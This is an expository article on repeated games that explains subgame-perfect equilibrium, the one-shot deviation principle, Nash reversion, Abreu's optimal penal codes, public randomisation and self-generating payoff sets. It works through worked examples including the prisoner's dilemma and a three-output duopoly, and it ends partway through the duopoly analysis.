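# Abreu's optimal penal codes and public correlation in repeated games

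## Repeated games, credible threats and public signals

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice every period, see what everyone did before, and can base their current actions on that record. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, calls such games "economists' basic model of long-run relationships", with uses ranging from collusion among firms to the credibility of governments.

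In a repeated game, players can reward and punish each other for earlier moves. A firm that would undercut its rival today may hold back if it expects the rival to start a price war tomorrow. But a price war would also hurt the rival, so the threat works only if the rival would carry it out. In the 1980s the economist Dilip Abreu worked out how harsh a punishment can be while the players still have reason to go through with it. Game theorists of the same period often also assumed that the players watch a common random draw, such as a coin toss, before each move. This assumption is convenient, but it raises the separate question of what else the draw adds.

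### The stage game and its average payoffs

The one-period game that the players repeat is the stage game. It consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each of them, and a payoff uᵢ(a) to each player i for every action profile a, that is, for every list of actions with one entry per player. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, uses this version, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

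| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player's payoff from D is exactly 1 higher than from C. So (D, D) is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, meaning the only profile from which neither player gains by changing only her own action, though both players prefer (C, C).

Now let them play forever, in periods 0, 1, 2 and so on. An infinite sequence of action profiles, one for each period, is a path. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, offers two readings of it: δ can express impatience, or it can be the probability that the relationship survives into another period. A player's average payoff from a path is

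(1−δ) × [uᵢ(a⁰) + δuᵢ(a¹) + δ²uᵢ(a²) + …].

The factor (1−δ) puts the sum on the scale of a single period, so a player who earns 2 in every period has an average payoff of 2. It also makes any average payoff equal to (1−δ) times today's payoff plus δ times the continuation payoff, which is the average payoff from tomorrow on, and nearly every calculation in the subject uses this formula.

The weights (1−δ), (1−δ)δ, (1−δ)δ² and so on add up to 1, so every pair of average payoffs is a weighted average of the four pairs in the table. The feasible payoffs therefore fill the quadrilateral with corners (2, 2), (0, 3), (3, 0) and (1, 1). A fixed path cannot reach every point in it when δ is near zero, because the first period has almost all the weight and the path's payoff is close to one of the corners.

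Feasibility limits the payoffs players can get together, and the security level limits how far the others can push down one player's payoff. It is the minimum, over the others' actions, of the maximum that player can earn against them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's best reply to C earns 3 and her best reply to D earns 1, so her security level is 1. No equilibrium of the repeated game can give her less because, as Ray points out, she knows in equilibrium what the others will do after every history and can make her best reply each time.

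This figure assumes that the other players choose definite, or pure, actions. It may be lower if they can randomise. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, gives the example of matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if two coins show the same side and loses 1 otherwise. Her opponent can hold her to 0 by mixing evenly, but only to 1 if he must pick a side. Here, "security level" means the figure for pure actions unless the text explicitly mentions mixing.

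### When a threat is credible

A history is the record of everything the players have done so far. A strategy fixes an action after every possible history, including histories that will never occur if all players follow their strategies. Those unused instructions are where the threats are, and an ordinary Nash equilibrium puts no discipline on them. Ali illustrates the trouble with a game he labels "Destroy the World":

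| | Bob: L | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: U** | 5, 5 | 0, −10 |
| **Ann: D** | 6, 2 | 0, −10 |

Suppose Ann and Bob plan to play (U, L) forever, and Bob threatens to play R in every later period if Ann ever picks D. By picking D, Ann would earn 6 once and 0 afterwards, an average of 6(1−δ), so she stays with U whenever δ is at least 1/6. These strategies then form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, since Bob never has to act on the threat. But if Ann did pick D, carrying out the threat would give Bob −10 in every period, while L would give him at least 2 whatever Ann does, so Ann has no reason to believe him.

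A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out. It is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating after any history, including histories that never arise if everyone follows the strategies. If the stage game has a Nash equilibrium, at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, because the players can repeat that Nash equilibrium regardless of what has happened.

### Why one-period deviations are enough

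This definition is hard to check directly because there are infinitely many histories, and after each of them a player could change her behaviour in infinitely many later periods. The one-shot deviation principle simplifies the check, because strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when no player, after any history, can gain by changing her action once and then returning to her strategy. Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* traces the idea to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming.

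The proof in LSE's lecture handout *Repeated Games* works backwards. Suppose a player gains from a plan that departs from her strategy in finitely many periods. If the last departure makes her better off from that point on, it is by itself a profitable one-period deviation. If it does not, she can drop it without losing any of the gain, and the same test applies to the departure before it. Because the plan as a whole is profitable, repeating this test must eventually yield a profitable one-period deviation.

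The remaining case is a plan with infinitely many departures, which discounting reduces to the finite case. Suppose the plan raises the player's average payoff by g, and let M be larger than the gap between any two payoffs in the stage game. Her actions after the first T periods can change her average payoff by less than δᵀM. For a large enough T this is below g/2, so her departures in the first T periods alone must gain her more than g/2, and the finite argument applies to them.

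The principle can fail without discounting or a similar condition. The same handout has a one-person example in which the player chooses a or b in each of infinitely many periods and gets 1 if she chooses a infinitely often, 0 otherwise. Always choosing b gives her 0, so it isn't optimal. But switching to a in any finite number of periods doesn't raise her payoff, because she would still not be choosing a infinitely often.

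In the prisoner's dilemma the principle reduces the question of cooperation to one line. Let both players cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and defect forever once somebody has. After a defection neither player can gain, since D is the best reply to D and nothing she does changes the future. Before any defection, cooperating is worth 2 and a single defection is worth 3 now and 1 ever after. So cooperation holds when

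2 ≥ (1−δ) × 3 + δ × 1, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

The principle can also reveal failures that are easy to miss. In tit-for-tat, a player starts with C and then copies the other's last action. One defection sets off an alternation in which the defector earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, an average of 3/(1+δ). This is no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation when δ is at least 1/2, so neither player gains by defecting first. But a victim who retaliates starts the same alternation in her favour and earns an average of 3/(1+δ), while forgiving returns both players to (C, C) and earns her 2. For any δ above 1/2 she would rather forgive, so her threat to retaliate is not credible. Tit-for-tat is therefore subgame-perfect in this game only at δ = 1/2.

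No arrangement in pure actions can sustain cooperation when δ is below 1/2. A player who is supposed to play C can always gain 1 today by defecting, and no punishment can push her payoff below 1 afterwards, so her continuation payoff from obeying must be at least 1/δ, which is more than 2. The two payoffs never add up to more than 4, so both players cannot have more than 2 at once, and (C, C) cannot be played after any history. Without (C, C), the payoffs add up to at most 3 in any period, so one player cannot have more than 2 while the other has at least 1, which rules out cooperation by one player alone. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, report the same break at 1/2 for their version of the game, with permanent defection as the only equilibrium below 1/2 and many others at 1/2.

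### Nash reversion and where it falls short

Punishing any deviation by playing a one-period Nash equilibrium forever is called Nash reversion, and the idea goes back to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Its attraction is that the punishment needs no policing. Each player is already making her best reply in every period of it. Write dᵢ for the most that player i can earn in one period by deviating from a profile a, and eᵢ for her payoff in the Nash equilibrium. The players can then sustain a in every period if, for each of them,

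uᵢ(a) ≥ (1−δ)dᵢ + δeᵢ.

If every player's payoff is strictly higher under *a* than in the Nash equilibrium, the inequality holds for all δ close enough to 1, which is the simplest form of Friedman's theorem.

In the prisoner's dilemma, no threat is harsher than this one, because permanent defection gives each player 1, which is the security level. The same is true of price competition when n firms have the same constant unit cost and all buyers go to the cheapest seller, because the one-period equilibrium leaves every firm with zero profit, its security level. A firm that keeps to a collusive price earns 1/n of the industry's profit in each period, but it can take nearly all of that profit once by undercutting slightly. Ray finds that firms can sustain any price between cost and the monopoly price when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so two firms need a δ of at least 1/2 and ten firms need at least 0.9.

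Many games are less obliging. If the one-period equilibrium pays a player well above her security level, going back to it may hardly hurt. Ray borrows an extreme case from Martin Osborne:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (A, A), which gives each player 4, while each player's security level is 1. Suppose the players want to keep playing (B, B). Nash reversion can't sustain this, because it would give a deviator 4 in every later period. The players can instead sustain (B, B) by threatening to both play C for two periods after any deviation and then return to (B, B). Any deviation during those two periods restarts the punishment.

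At the start of the punishment, a player expects payoffs of 0, 0 and then 2 forever, an average of 2δ². If she refuses to play C, she earns 1 today and the punishment restarts tomorrow. She complies when 2δ² ≥ (1−δ) + δ × 2δ², which simplifies to δ² ≥ 1/2, or δ of at least about 0.71. The other two conditions, for the second period of punishment and for the path of (B, B), are easier to satisfy. At the threshold, the punishment is worth exactly 1, the security level, so no credible threat could be harsher.

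Nobody would choose (B, B) over (A, A), and Ray treats the example as a teaching device, but the same gap appears in an oligopoly where firms choose quantities. The one-period equilibrium leaves the firms with positive profits, well above the level to which a rival could reduce them, and they could earn more by colluding. With a harsher punishment in place of eᵢ, the inequality above holds at lower values of δ, so impatient firms can collude more. According to *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), the severity of credible punishments is the fundamental determinant of the limits of collusion.

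The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs above their security levels, but it is little help when players' patience is fixed and moderate. In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) describes the strongest credible threats at a given δ using an optimal penal code, which lists the worst credible punishment for each player.

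### A signal that everyone sees

In *Correlated Equilibria*, Roth (2025) describes two drivers approaching a crossing from different roads. Each gets 1 for going while the other stops, 0 for stopping, and −100 if both go. In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver gets 0. In a third equilibrium both drivers randomise, which gives each an average payoff of 0 and occasionally causes a crash. A traffic light does better by letting one driver go half the time and the other go the rest of the time, so they never collide. Drivers who randomised independently could not reproduce this, because if each went some of the time, they would sometimes go at once.

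The light is a public signal, a random draw unrelated to past play that all players see before they act. In a repeated game there is a new draw at the start of every period, usually a number ω distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and past draws become part of the history. The draw changes nobody's payoffs and only gives the players something to coordinate on. The players may generate it themselves, as Fudenberg and Maskin allow in *Nash and perfect equilibria of discounted repeated games*. The simplest use of the signal is to average payoffs across equilibria. If one equilibrium gives payoffs (3, 1) and another gives (1, 3), choosing between them with a fair coin before the first period gives expected payoffs of (2, 2).

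Obedience has to be worthwhile after the draw, when each player knows what it asks of her. Suppose the players of the prisoner's dilemma toss a coin each period to decide who plays C while the other plays D, with permanent defection as the threat. Before the toss the arrangement is worth 1.5 to each of them at every δ, comfortably above the 1 they would get from defecting forever. The player who has just lost the toss sees things differently. Obeying brings her 0 today and 1.5 on average from tomorrow, worth 1.5δ in all; defecting brings 1 today and 1 afterwards. She obeys only if δ is at least 2/3. In general, writing a(ω) for the profile that the players attach to the draw ω, wᵢ for player i's continuation payoff if all obey, and pᵢ for her continuation payoff once punishment starts, the condition is

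(1−δ)uᵢ(a(ω)) + δwᵢ ≥ (1−δ)dᵢ(a(ω)) + δpᵢ

for every player and every ω separately. An average over ω would be enough only if players could bind themselves before the draw.

When a player mixes privately, the others see only the resulting action, not the randomisation, so they cannot tell whether she used the right probabilities. She will therefore mix as prescribed only if she is indifferent among the actions involved. To keep her indifferent, Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, have to adjust her later payoffs according to the actions she takes. With a public signal, by contrast, everyone knows which action each player should take and sees any deviation at once.

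Private recommendations also differ in that each player learns only her own instruction and has to guess the others'. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* describes a defective traffic light, where green on one road makes red on the other likely but not certain. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, use a game of Chicken. If both players choose Y, each gets 14. If one chooses X against Y, she gets 17 and the other gets 11. If both choose X, each gets 2. In a single play, no public signal can sustain (Y, Y), because each player would expect the other to choose Y and would switch to X for 17. A mediator can sustain it as one of several outcomes by picking (X, Y), (Y, X) or (Y, Y) with equal probability and telling each player only her own part. A player who hears "Y" does not know whether the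 other heard X or Y, so obeying earns her 12.5 on average, while switching to X earns only 9.5.

With three or more players, two who coordinate secretly may be able to push a third below her security level. A public signal never allows this, because the punished player also sees the draw and can respond to it.

With a shared signal, any average of two equilibrium payoffs is also an equilibrium payoff, and more patience never removes one. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games*, a 2010 article, gives an example without a signal in which the equilibrium payoffs have gaps however patient the players are, and more patience can eliminate payoffs that pure strategies supported before. A harder question is whether a signal can do more than average over equilibria that exist without it, by letting players set a reward or punishment at exactly the size an incentive requires.

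## Abreu's theorem: one punishment per player is enough

How much a public signal adds depends on how much the players can achieve without one. For pure strategies, Abreu showed how much that is at every discount factor, including the moderate ones where the folk theorem is little help.

### Strategies as lists of paths

A pure strategy profile in a repeated game specifies an action for each player after every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially. The prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes per period, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories after ten periods.

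Abreu first described pure strategy profiles by the paths they produce. A profile specifies an initial path, which the players follow if nobody deviates. After any deviation from the path in force, including a deviation from a punishment, it specifies a new path, called a punishment, that begins in the next period. There may be infinitely many punishments, and the choice among them may depend on who deviated, when, how, and what deviations came before.

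A simple strategy profile for n players needs only n + 1 paths: the intended path Q⁰ and one punishment path Qⁱ for each player i. The players start on Q⁰. Whenever player i alone deviates from whichever path they are on, all players move to the first period of Qⁱ. If two or more players deviate at once, everyone continues on the current path. Joint deviations can be ignored because each player judges her own deviation assuming that the others stick to the plan.

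The profile in which both players defect forever after any defection is simple. Q⁰ is (C, C) forever, and both punishment paths are (D, D) forever. Tit-for-tat is not simple, because a player's deviations can lead to different paths depending on when she makes them. If player 1 defects out of mutual cooperation, play alternates between (C, D) and (D, C) from the next period on. But if she defects again in a period when she is supposed to play C, both players play D from then on.

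Simple profiles are also easy to check. Take any path and write a(t) for its action profile at date t and vᵢ(t) for player i's average payoff from that date on. As before, dᵢ(a) is the most she can earn in one period when the others play their part of a. If her punishment path is worth qᵢ to her from its start, the one-shot deviation principle implies that the profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever

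vᵢ(t) ≥ (1−δ)dᵢ(a(t)) + δqᵢ

for every player and every date on each of the n + 1 paths.

### Why a worst equilibrium exists

From here on, wᵢ stands for the lowest payoff that player i gets in any pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium. The existence of a lowest payoff needs proof, because her equilibrium payoffs might approach some number without reaching it, as the sequence 1.1, 1.01, 1.001, … approaches 1. For every punishment there would then be a slightly harsher one, and no penal code would be optimal. Abreu calls the existence of worst equilibria the key to his result and derives it from simple profiles.

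An argument of this kind is short when each player has finitely many actions and the stage game has a Nash equilibrium in pure actions, so that the repeated game has at least one equilibrium. For the moment, let wᵢ be only the greatest lower bound of player i's equilibrium payoffs. Choose a sequence of equilibria whose payoffs to her approach wᵢ. There are finitely many action profiles, so infinitely many of the equilibrium paths begin with the same one. Keep those paths. Infinitely many of them also agree in the second period, so keep those, and continue in the same way.

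The profiles chosen at each step form a new path, Qⁱ. For any T, some of the original paths agree with Qⁱ for the first T periods and give player i payoffs arbitrarily close to wᵢ. Later periods have a total weight of only δᵀ, so Qⁱ gives player i exactly wᵢ.

Would the players follow it? On each of the original paths, a player j who deviates at date t faces some equilibrium from the next period on, which gives her at least wⱼ. Because she doesn't gain by deviating,

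vⱼ(t) ≥ (1−δ)dⱼ(a(t)) + δwⱼ.

Both sides converge along the sequence, so the inequality also holds on Qⁱ. We construct such a path for every player and use Q¹, …, Qⁿ as the punishments. Player j's payoff from starting Qʲ is exactly wⱼ, the value in the inequality, so no player gains by deviating from any of these paths. Each wᵢ is therefore player i's payoff in some equilibrium, and the n paths form an optimal penal code.

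The same construction works for any convergent sequence of equilibrium payoffs, so the set of equilibrium payoffs contains all its limits. Since the set is also bounded, it is compact. Ray proves this for infinite action sets too, as long as those sets are compact and payoffs vary continuously with actions.

### The theorem and its proof

Abreu's theorem says that a path is the path of some pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when, for every player i and every date t,

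vᵢ(t) ≥ (1−δ)dᵢ(a(t)) + δwᵢ.

Suppose first that the path belongs to some equilibrium, however complicated. In *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (2004), Mailath, Nocke and White stress that after any history the players face the same repeated game as at the start. So if player i deviates at date t, the strategies for the rest of the game form an equilibrium of that game, which gives her at least wᵢ. Replacing it with her worst equilibrium can only lower the right-hand side of her incentive condition and does not change the left-hand side, so obeying is still at least as good as deviating.

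Conversely, suppose a path satisfies the inequality and the players punish each deviation from it with the deviator's path in the optimal penal code. By assumption, nobody gains by leaving the intended path. Leaving a punishment path doesn't help either, because each one is an equilibrium path and so satisfies the same inequality.

The second half of the proof also covers the punishers' incentives. Player 1's worst path may be unpleasant for player 2, who has to take part in it. But it is an equilibrium path, so the inequality also holds for player 2, with her own worst payoff w₂ as the threat.

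The penal code enters the inequality only through the n numbers w₁, …, wₙ, so two different penal codes support the same paths if they give each deviator the same payoff. A punishment much milder than the worst credible one may also be enough to support a path. In the game with actions A, B and C from Ray's notes, (A, A) gives each player 4, (B, B) gives 2 and (C, C) gives 0. A player who deviates from (B, B) gets 3. At δ = 0.6, the players can keep to (B, B) if the deviator's payoff q from the punishment satisfies 2 ≥ 0.4 × 3 + 0.6q, so any credible punishment that gives the deviator 4/3 or less is enough.

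### Why restarting the punishment works

A punishment may ask its victim to act against her immediate interest. In the same game, a player who faces (C, C) gets 0 by playing C and could get 1 by playing A or B. The two-period punishment in Ray's example, which returns to (B, B) afterwards, is credible only when δ is at least about 0.71. A single period of (C, C) does better. It is worth 2δ to the player at its start, and refusing to play C earns her 1 today and the same punishment tomorrow. She complies when

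2δ ≥ (1−δ) + δ × 2δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.6, complying is worth 1.2 and refusing 1.12. By refusing, she gains 0.4 in weighted payoff today but loses 0.48 because the return to (B, B) comes a period later. The two-period punishment, though it looks harsher, does not work as a threat at this δ. It would be worth only 0.72 to her, and she would refuse every time because she can always earn her security level of 1.

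The one-period punishment also deters deviations from (B, B) whenever δ ≥ 1/2. No penal code can sustain (B, B) at a lower δ, because even if w equals the security level of 1, the theorem requires 2 ≥ 3(1−δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The same reasoning applies to any optimal punishment. At the start, the player expects an average payoff of wᵢ if she obeys. If she resists, she gets at most dᵢ in the first period and wᵢ from then on. Obeying is optimal only if wᵢ ≥ (1−δ)dᵢ + δwᵢ, which reduces to wᵢ ≥ dᵢ. The others' first actions must therefore limit her best-reply payoff to wᵢ or less. If obeying gives her less than dᵢ in the first period, it also gives her less than wᵢ, and the rest of the path must give her more than wᵢ to bring the average back up. Resisting delays that improvement, and however often she resists, her average payoff never exceeds wᵢ.

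### Why the punishment need not fit the crime

Suppose a player has a mild deviation that gains her 1 today and a severe one that gains her 5. A threat that deters the severe deviation is more than enough to deter the mild one. The extra severity doesn't hurt the players in this model, because they see every action exactly, make no mistakes and, in equilibrium, never have to carry out the punishment. Ray concludes that there is no reason to tailor punishments to deviations in a discounted repeated game, unless the reason comes from outside the model.

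Earlier theorists who worked without discounting did tailor them. Fudenberg and Maskin show what happens to that approach under discounting with a game that has the following payoffs:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Player 1: D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player's security level is 0. Suppose the plan is to play (C, C) three times, then (D, D) once, and repeat, which gives each player an average of about 1/2 per period. A player who plays C when (D, D) is due gains 1. In the undiscounted proofs of Aumann and Shapley and of Rubinstein, the other player then plays D just long enough to cancel the gain. The deviator replies with C and gets 0 per period instead of about 1/2, so the punishment lasts three periods.

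But the punisher gets −2 in each of those periods. To make him carry out the punishment, the players need to threaten him with a longer one if he refuses, and with these figures it has to last 17 periods. Whoever punishes him would then get −2 for 17 periods, so the punishment for refusing to do that has to last 87 periods, and each further punishment has to be longer still.

Players who don't discount can make all these threats. With discounting, even an endless punishment reduces a player's payoff by only a limited amount, and the sequence soon requires a larger loss. Fudenberg and Maskin find that each further level requires a δ closer to 1, and that no δ below 1 is enough for every level.

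A simple profile sustains the same plan at δ = 0.9. After any deviation, both players play D for three periods and then restart the plan from its first (C, C). Any deviation during those three periods restarts the punishment. The punishment is worth about 0.149 to each player at its start. A player who instead switches to C gets 0 today and then faces the punishment again, for a total value of about 0.134. On the intended path, a player due to play D expects about 0.42 from obeying and the same 0.134 from deviating.

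Fudenberg and Maskin use punishments of this kind to prove their two-player folk theorem, taking from Abreu the idea that a punishment need not depend on earlier history. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) still uses a variation of his simple strategies to prove a folk theorem about strategies that remain an equilibrium at every δ close enough to 1.

Abreu's theorem does not extend to undiscounted games, because the existence proof relies on distant periods mattering less and less. Suppose players care only about their long-run average payoff. A path with payoff 0 for k periods and 1 in every later period has a value of 1, however large k is. As k grows, these paths approach one with payoff 0 forever, which has a value of 0. The limit of a sequence of equilibrium paths can therefore have a quite different value from the paths in the sequence, so the step of the proof that produces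 a worst equilibrium fails.

### The same theory in terms of payoffs

In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) worked directly with the set of equilibrium payoffs rather than with strategies. In their setting, players do not observe each other's actions perfectly. Ray and Ali give the simpler version for observed actions.

Let E be a compact set of payoff vectors, each with one payoff per player, and let mᵢ be the lowest payoff to player i in E. The set E supports a vector p if there are an action profile a and a vector p′ in E such that, for every player i,

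pᵢ = (1−δ)uᵢ(a) + δp′ᵢ and pᵢ ≥ (1−δ)dᵢ(a) + δmᵢ.

Under the first condition, p combines today's payoffs from a with continuation payoffs p′. Under the second, no player gains by deviating from a if a deviator then gets her lowest payoff in E. Ali compares continuation payoffs to the pay an employer promises a worker, except that the players can promise only payoffs they can produce themselves. The operator φ maps E to φ(E), the set of all vectors that E supports.

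A set E is self-generating if every vector in it also belongs to φ(E). Every vector in such a set is an equilibrium payoff. To obtain a given vector in E, the players start with the action profile that supports it. If everyone obeys, they move to the continuation vector; if player i alone deviates, they move to a vector in E that is worst for her. The new vector is also in E, so it has its own action profile and continuation, and the players can repeat the process forever. No player gains from a single deviation after any history, so these strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

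This argument requires E to be bounded. Otherwise the players could receive 0 every period while their promised future payoff grew by a factor of 1/δ each period and never arrived. If E is bounded, the present value of the payoffs promised after date T goes to zero as T grows, so today's promised value must equal the present value of the payoffs along the path.

Ali sets an exercise with this game:

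| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | −2, 0 |
| **Player 1: M** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| **Player 1: D** | 0, −2 | 0, −2 | −4, −4 |

The Nash equilibrium is (U, L). For δ of at least 1/2, the set {(1, 1), (2, 2)} is self-generating, which means that Nash reversion sustains (M, M). At δ = 1/3 that set is no longer self-generating, but {(2, 2), (−2, −2)} is. The players support (2, 2) with (M, M) today and (2, 2) again tomorrow. They support (−2, −2) with (D, R) today, which gives each of them −4, and (2, 2) tomorrow, for an average of −4 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = −2. A player who deviates from (D, R) gets −2 today and −2 afterwards, so she gains nothing. Her security level is also −2, so this is her worst equilibrium payoff.

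Self-generation can also answer questions that are awkward to settle by constructing strategies one at a time. Ray remarks that in the game with actions A, B and C, just above the threshold of 0.71, no equilibrium brings the players down to exactly their security level of 1, because the punishment has to last a whole number of periods. That is right for punishments that consist of (C, C) for a while and (B, B) ever after. Other paths do reach it. Consider the set of all payoff pairs (x, x) with x between 1 and 4, whose worst payoff is 1:

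| Profile today | Payoff today | Best one-period deviation | Values of x it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 0 | 1 | 1 to 4δ |
| (B, B) | 2 | 3 | 3−2δ to 2+2δ |
| (A, A) | 4 | no gain | 4−3δ to 4 |

For every δ of at least 1/2, the three ranges together cover all values from 1 to 4. The whole set is then self-generating, and the worst equilibrium payoff is exactly 1. At δ = 0.8, a player who is to receive 1 and gets 0 today must expect 1.25 from tomorrow on. Two more periods of (C, C) raise this expected payoff to 1.5625 and then to about 1.95. A period of (A, A) then pays her 4 and lowers it to about 1.44, and the path continues with an irregular mixture of (C, C) and (A, A).

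The set V of all equilibrium payoffs is the largest set that φ leaves unchanged. Every equilibrium payoff combines a first action profile with equilibrium payoffs from the next period on, and V contains a worst punishment for each player, so V lies inside φ(V). A larger set supports at least as much as a smaller one, so φ(V) lies inside φ(φ(V)). This makes φ(V) self-generating, so it lies inside V, and the two sets are equal. Any other set that φ leaves unchanged is also self-generating, so it lies inside V.

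Ray uses the same operator to give a second proof that V is compact. He adds all of V's limit points to V and shows that the enlarged set is self-generating. All its members are therefore equilibrium payoffs, so V already contains its limit points.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only pure strategies. Repeated matching pennies has no pure-strategy equilibrium at any δ. In such an equilibrium, each player could predict the other's next move and win 1 in every period, so both would need an average payoff of at least 1, which is impossible because their payoffs always add up to 0. Where pure equilibria exist, randomising may allow harsher punishments.

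The theorem also depends on players observing each other's actions exactly. If they see only noisy evidence, they sometimes punish somebody who obeyed, so needlessly severe punishments reduce payoffs. Abreu and colleagues showed that efficient equilibria can still have a fairly simple "bang-bang" form, in which continuation payoffs come only from the extreme points of the equilibrium payoff set. The theorem also assumes that everyone moves simultaneously within each period, and Mailath and colleagues show that it can fail when players move in turn.

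Even where the theorem applies, it does not give the value of wᵢ. A path is an equilibrium path if it passes a test that involves wᵢ, and wᵢ is the lowest payoff among the paths that pass. More than one number can satisfy this circular definition. In Ali's game at δ = 1/3, suppose the worst available threat were 1, the payoff in the one-period equilibrium. A player who gives up 1 today by obeying would then need a continuation payoff of at least 3. In every profile except (U, L), some player gives up 1 or more by obeying. But if one player's continuation payoff is 3, the other gets 0 in every period, which is less than the supposed minimum of 1. The only path that passes is therefore (U, L) forever, so the lowest payoff is 1, as supposed, even though the true value of wᵢ is −2.

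The players can sustain cooperation at (M, M) because a deviator would face (D, R) as punishment, and they are willing to play (D, R) because (M, M) follows. An analysis that begins with Nash reversion misses both the cooperation and the punishment.

Sometimes wᵢ can be found from two bounds: it is at least player i's security level and at most what she gets from any punishment that passes the test. The bounds meet in both three-action games, but Ray warns that optimal punishments may be hard to compute in applications. Ali describes a general method, which starts with all feasible payoffs and applies the operator repeatedly. Each round removes payoffs that the remaining ones cannot support, and the payoffs that survive every round are exactly the equilibrium payoffs. Because the method approaches V from outside, it cannot stop at a smaller self-confirming set such as {(1, 1)}.

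## A duopoly with three output levels

A small example from Abreu's 1988 article is simple enough to compare punishments by hand. Two firms each choose a low (L), medium (M) or high (H) output. Ray describes the game as a stripped-down version of competition in quantities:

| | Firm 2: L | Firm 2: M | Firm 2: H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: L** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **Firm 1: M** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
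| **Firm 1: H** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The firms' joint profit is highest at (L, L), but a firm's best reply to L is M, which earns it 15. M is also the best reply to M, so (M, M) is the one-period equilibrium, and each firm earns 7 there. A firm's best reply to H is L, which earns it 0. This is the firm's security level, and its rival cannot lower it by randomising, because L never earns less than 0.

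Suppose the firms want to play (L, L) forever, and a deviator's punishment is worth q to it from the start. Neither firm deviates if

10 ≥ 15(1−δ) + δq.

No equilibrium can make q lower than 0, and with q = 0 the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/3. No threat is therefore strong enough when δ < 1/3. For larger δ, whether a threat is strong enough depends on how close to 0 the firms can credibly bring q.

### Four punishments

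Under Nash reversion q is 7, so collusion requires 10 ≥ 15 − 8δ, or δ ≥ 5/8.

Ray compares this with three other punishments. In one, both firms produce H for one period after any deviation and then return to (L, L). This punishment is worth q = −15(1−δ) + 10δ = 25δ − 15 to each firm. A firm that refuses to produce H can switch to L and earn 0 today, but the punishment restarts tomorrow. It complies if q ≥ δq, which requires q ≥ 0 and so δ ≥ 3/5. The condition for staying at (L, L) is much weaker and already holds at δ = 1/5, so the firms' willingness to carry out the punishment is the limit on collusion here.

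This punishment can be harsher than a payoff of 7 forever and still be credible because it varies over time. At δ = 0.6 it is worth exactly 0, but its value rises with δ because more patient firms put more weight on the return to (L, L). At δ = 0.88 it is worth 7, the same as Nash reversion, and above that it is milder.

A punishment can also depend on who deviated. From here on, the punished firm's action comes first in each pair. Suppose the firms play (M, H) once and then (L, M) forever. The punished firm gets −4 and then 3 in every later period, an average of 7δ − 4. In the first period it could produce L instead and earn 0, so it complies only if 7δ − 4 ≥ 0, or δ ≥ 4/7. Later, when it earns 3 by producing L against M, it could earn 7 once by switching to M. It does not do so if

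3 ≥ 7(1−δ) + δ(7δ − 4).

This rearranges to (7δ − 4)(1−δ) ≥ 0, which gives the same threshold of 4/7. The rival gives up 2 in the first period, because it earns 5 by playing H against M and could earn 7 by playing M. It then earns 15 in every later period, whereas refusing to play H would start its own punishment, so its incentive condition is easy to meet.

Ray's last punishment is (L, H) forever. The punished firm earns 0 in every period and cannot gain by deviating, because it is already making its best reply. The rival earns 7 per period. It could earn 15 for one period by switching to M, but it would then become the punished firm and earn 0 from then on. It keeps producing H if 7 ≥ 15(1−δ), that is, if δ ≥ 8/15.

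When δ is at least 8/15, this pair of paths, one for each firm, is an optimal penal code, because no equilibrium can give a firm less than 0. The firms could also start on one of these paths even if neither has deviated, and one of them would then earn 0 forever instead of the 7 it gets in the one-period equilibrium. Ray remarks that a theory meant to explain why players cooperate also explains how they might do worse than if they played the game once.

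### The punished firm's part in its own punishment

All four punishments fail when δ is below 8/15 (about 0.53), which leaves the range from 1/3 to 8/15 unsettled. The derivation that settles it is not in Ray's notes, but it uses only the payoff table.

If a punishment restarts whenever the punished firm deviates, it is worth at least as much to that firm as its best reply in the first period, which earns 15 against L, 7 against M and 0 against H. Any punishment harsher than Nash reversion must therefore begin with the rival producing H. The punished firm's output in that period remains to be chosen.

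| Punished firm's output against H | Its payoff today | Its gain from the best deviation | Rival's payoff today | Rival's gain from the best deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| M | −4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
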